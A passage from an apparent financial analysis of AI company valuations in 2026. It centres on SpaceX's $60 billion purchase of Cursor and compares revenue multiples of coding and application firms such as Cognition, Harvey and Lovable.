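| Lovable | August 2026 | $13.3 billion | $500 million to $600 million | 22 to 27 |
| Harvey | March 2026 | $11 billion | $195 million to $300 million | 37 to 56 |
| Harvey | September 2026 | $15.5 billion | $300 million in May, probably higher by September | Up to 52 |
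| Sierra | May 2026 | $15.8 billion | $150 million to $200 million | 79 to 105 |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $852 billion | About $24 billion | About 36 |
| Thomson Reuters | Around May 2026 | $37 billion | $7.7 billion (full year) | 4.8 |

Thomson Reuters, a listed company that sells legal databases and software, is the baseline. Its multiple shows what investors pay for an established business growing by about 5% a year, though one company cannot represent the whole listed software industry.

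Cursor's price was remarkably high in dollars but not as a multiple of revenue. At 30 times revenue in April, its multiple was close to those of Anthropic and OpenAI and well below those of Cognition and Sierra. By June, it was the lowest of any AI company in the table. At Cognition's December multiple, Cursor would have been worth over $220 billion on revenue of $4 billion. That isn't a realistic price for Cursor, because younger companies usually have higher multiples when they have more room to grow, but it shows how much investors were willing to pay, relative to revenue, for a smaller competitor.

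Filevine, which makes case management software for lawyers, raised money at a $3 billion valuation, about 15 times its 2025 revenue of $205 million by Sacra's figures. That is roughly Cursor's June multiple. Filevine's revenue grew 58% that year, far more slowly than Cursor's, but conventional software like Filevine's usually costs much less to deliver than AI software.

### Did the sale raise other valuations?

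Valuations of several AI application companies rose after SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor. Cognition's tripled between May and December, Harvey's rose 41% between March and September, and Lovable's doubled between December 2025 and August 2026. The latest known valuations of Replit and Sierra date from before June, so they can't show whether the deal had an effect.

Most of the increase in valuations came from higher sales. Cognition's revenue grew about 2.8-fold while its valuation tripled, so its multiple barely moved. Lovable's multiple was about the same in August as in December. If the sale had persuaded investors to value application revenue more highly, these multiples should have risen, unless slower growth had offset the effect. Growth doesn't seem to have slowed at Cognition, whose revenue rose by about 16% a month both before and after September.

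Comparing prices before June with those after August is less useful than it looks, because SpaceX announced the $60 billion figure on 21 April, so investors in Cognition and Sierra already knew it in May. By early July, five weeks before SpaceX completed the purchase, Lovable was discussing a new price of $13.2 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *Lovable is reportedly in talks to raise $300M at a $13.2bn valuation*. The completion gave investors little new information, since nearly everyone expected it.

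AI companies that don't sell applications also rose in value. The valuation of Modal, which rents out computing power for AI, went from $4.65 billion to $15.75 billion in five months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*). Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies, was valued at $13 billion in June and was negotiating at up to $30 billion by November (Dina, 2026, *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round*). Investors were paying more for much of the AI industry and might have done so without the Cursor deal. The comparison is imperfect because Modal and Baseten sell to application companies and benefit when investors expect those companies to grow.

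The sale could have directly helped Cognition raise money. Venture firms generally avoid owning stakes in direct competitors, so the sale left Andreessen Horowitz and Accel, which had both led rounds in Cursor, freer to back Cognition. Both led Cognition's September round as new investors, and more bidders tend to raise the price. The sale also removed the largest independent coding company as an option for investors. This is an inference from the dates and the investors' names, though, and Cognition's own growth would have attracted investors anyway.

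### The case that applications can hold great value

In April, before SpaceX stepped in, investors were negotiating to put $2 billion of cash into Cursor at a valuation of more than $50 billion. Unlike SpaceX, they did not have Grok to improve or highly priced SpaceX stock to spend. SpaceX's $60 billion was at most 20% higher, and buyers of listed companies often pay 20% to 40% above the market price for control. Judging by the headline numbers, SpaceX's particular needs added hardly anything to the price.

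The investors in the proposed round at $50 billion wanted to put in $2 billion for just under 4% of Cursor, probably as preferred stock with a right to get their money back first. If Cursor had later sold for $20 billion, such investors could have recovered their full $2 billion, while the same stake in ordinary shares would have brought about $770 million. SpaceX had no such protection when it bought all the shares. So $50 billion overstates what those investors thought the whole company was worth, and they never completed the round.

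Cognition's December round is stronger evidence, because investors did complete it. They invested over $3 billion at a valuation above Cursor's sale price, though Cognition had about a third of Cursor's May revenue. Cognition reported that daily use of Devin's finished code changes had nearly doubled since September, and named Nvidia, Goldman Sachs and NASA as customers. An application company could evidently reach this kind of price without SpaceX as a buyer.

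These investors may have been too optimistic. When Cognition's talks became public in November, the technology critic Ed Zitron asked why it needed $5 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *Cognition funding talks value the Devin maker at $75bn*. It's a good question, because mature software companies can often fund their growth from revenue. Cognition said it would spend the money on more capable agents and software security, but it did not publish a gross margin, which would have helped to answer him. Funding rounds show that investors expect applications to become very profitable, but most of the companies have yet to show that profit.

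### The case that the price reflected one buyer

SpaceX had unusual reasons to want Cursor, whose data and customers could help make up for Grok's weakness in coding. Anthropic and OpenAI already collected similar data through their own coding tools, so Cursor's data was probably worth less to them. Buying a small stake in Cursor would not give an investor a better version of Grok.

This is a better explanation of why SpaceX was the buyer than of the price. OpenAI had considered buying Cursor in 2025, so at least one other company could see a use for it. If SpaceX's needs had pushed the price far above what Cursor was worth to anyone else, the gap between $60 billion and the valuation in the April funding round should have been larger. This evidence isn't conclusive, because investors in that round may already have expected a buyer like SpaceX.

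A better reason for caution about the price is that Cursor's holders were paid in SpaceX shares. Morningstar estimated that those shares were worth $62 each. At that value, the 464.5 million shares and awards the holders received were worth only about $29 billion before subtracting the options' exercise prices, or about 7 times Cursor's revenue of $4 billion.

If Morningstar is right, the $60 billion price reflects the stock market's enthusiasm for SpaceX as much as the value of an AI application. The $29 billion figure would then be the value of the shares SpaceX gave up, not of Cursor itself. Cash investors had been prepared to invest at a much higher valuation, and Cursor's owners took the shares expecting to sell them eventually at a market price.

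The evidence supports the view that many investors valued Cursor highly more than the view that SpaceX's needs created the price. SpaceX's highly priced stock made it easier to agree to $60 billion, but it doesn't explain why investors were willing to pay cash at a $50 billion valuation. Neither point shows whether Cursor can keep enough of its revenue to be worth that much.

### Who keeps the money from AI coding

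A customer's payment for AI coding can end up as profit for the application company, the model maker or the owner of the chips. Model makers have lower costs when they sell their own coding tools, and they can refuse to supply a competitor, as OpenAI decided to do with Cursor. Application companies can make model makers compete by sending each job to whichever model offers the best combination of quality and price.

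Valuations in early 2026 didn't favor either model makers or application companies. Investors valued Anthropic at 27 times annualized revenue, Cursor at 30 and OpenAI at about 36. Cursor's multiple was surprisingly high given that a large part of its revenue went straight to model makers.

Chip owners may do better than both application companies and model developers. Sacra counted about $33 billion of future yearly AI revenue for SpaceX, with roughly $26 billion from computing contracts with Anthropic and Google and about $4 billion from Cursor. Those contracts also bring costs, since SpaceX has to buy and run the chips. But they show how much of the money spent on AI applications and models goes on to data centers.

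Customers may also keep most of the benefit. Cognition reports that the bank Citi has made Devin available to 14,000 engineers and gained more than 20 times what it spent. If that is accurate, Cognition receives less than five cents for every dollar of benefit and has to pay for models out of that. It may have room to raise its prices, but if competition is keeping them low, the company could be extremely useful without becoming very profitable.

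#### Open tools and cheaper models

Open-source harnesses, which are free alternatives to the agent software inside products such as Cursor, are the newest source of pressure on prices. The Next Web reported in August that businesses were adopting them to send work to cheaper models, and that some customers had tried them because Cursor raised its prices.

A harness can save money by sorting jobs according to difficulty. It sends a simple job, such as renaming a function throughout a project, to a small model, then runs the project's tests. If the tests fail, it passes the job to a better, more expensive model. Suppose a company has 100 jobs that would cost $1 each on the best model. If the harness sends 80 of them to a model that costs 5 cents a job and the other 20 to the best model, the bill falls from $100 to $24.

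Some companies told The Next Web that they had cut costs by 97%. This is possible, but it can't be typical of demanding work. In the example, a 97% cut leaves $3, which three jobs on the best model would use up. A company that saved that much must have been using expensive models for work that a cheaper one could do, or have given up some quality. But savings of 50% to 80% would be enough to threaten Cursor's prices, because customers can compare its subscription with a free tool plus the cost of the models.

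Cheaper models can also help application companies, depending on whether their customers have alternatives. Suppose a company charges $100 and pays $90 for models. If the price of models halves and the company can still charge $100, its gross profit rises from $10 to $55. If free tools force it to charge $50, its gross profit falls to $5.

Application companies are responding by training their own models. Harvey introduced its first in 2026, starting from a freely available model, as Cursor had done with Composer 2. But competitors and customers can download the same starting models, so the advantage has to come from the data these companies add, such as records of how programmers correct an answer. Companies with plenty of such data and many paying customers are likely to gain the most from open models, and Cursor had both when SpaceX bought it.

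The Next Web drew two opposing lessons from the shift to cheaper tools. If companies compete on the cost of each task, owning chips is an advantage, which supports SpaceX's purchase. If the tool itself is becoming cheap and replaceable, $60 billion was too much to pay for one. The article concluded that only one of these can be right, which seems too strong. Cursor could be worth more inside SpaceX than on its own because its computing costs less there, and still be worth less than $60 billion because free tools have pushed down what it can charge. Cursor's gross margin would be the most useful figure for judging this, but SpaceX has not published it.

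### How far one sale can be generalized

The Cursor sale disproves the claim that all applications built on other companies' models are worthless "wrappers" that the model makers will soon replace. Cursor began with other companies' models, and four years after its founding, its owners exchanged it for stock with a market value of $60 billion. However, one sale doesn't establish what a typical application company is worth.

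Cursor's multiple is a poor guide to other companies' valuations. At 15 times revenue, Cognition would have been worth $21 billion in December instead of $78 billion. At 30 times, Lovable would have been worth $18 billion by September, more than the $13.3 billion its investors had just agreed to. The gaps are large because these companies sell to different customers, grow at different speeds and probably spend different shares of their revenue on models.

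Part of Cursor's value to SpaceX also came from its data on work that a computer can check, which most applications lack. Harvey's legal work and Sierra's customer conversations produce data too, but it is often harder to tell automatically whether a contract clause or a reply to an angry customer is good. A buyer that wants training data would have less reason to pay Cursor's price for either company.

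The comparison also includes only successful application companies, all of which had just raised hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Companies that can't raise money rarely announce a valuation, and small ones often close without anyone publishing one. Even if every valuation in the table proved correct, the average AI application company could be worth very little.
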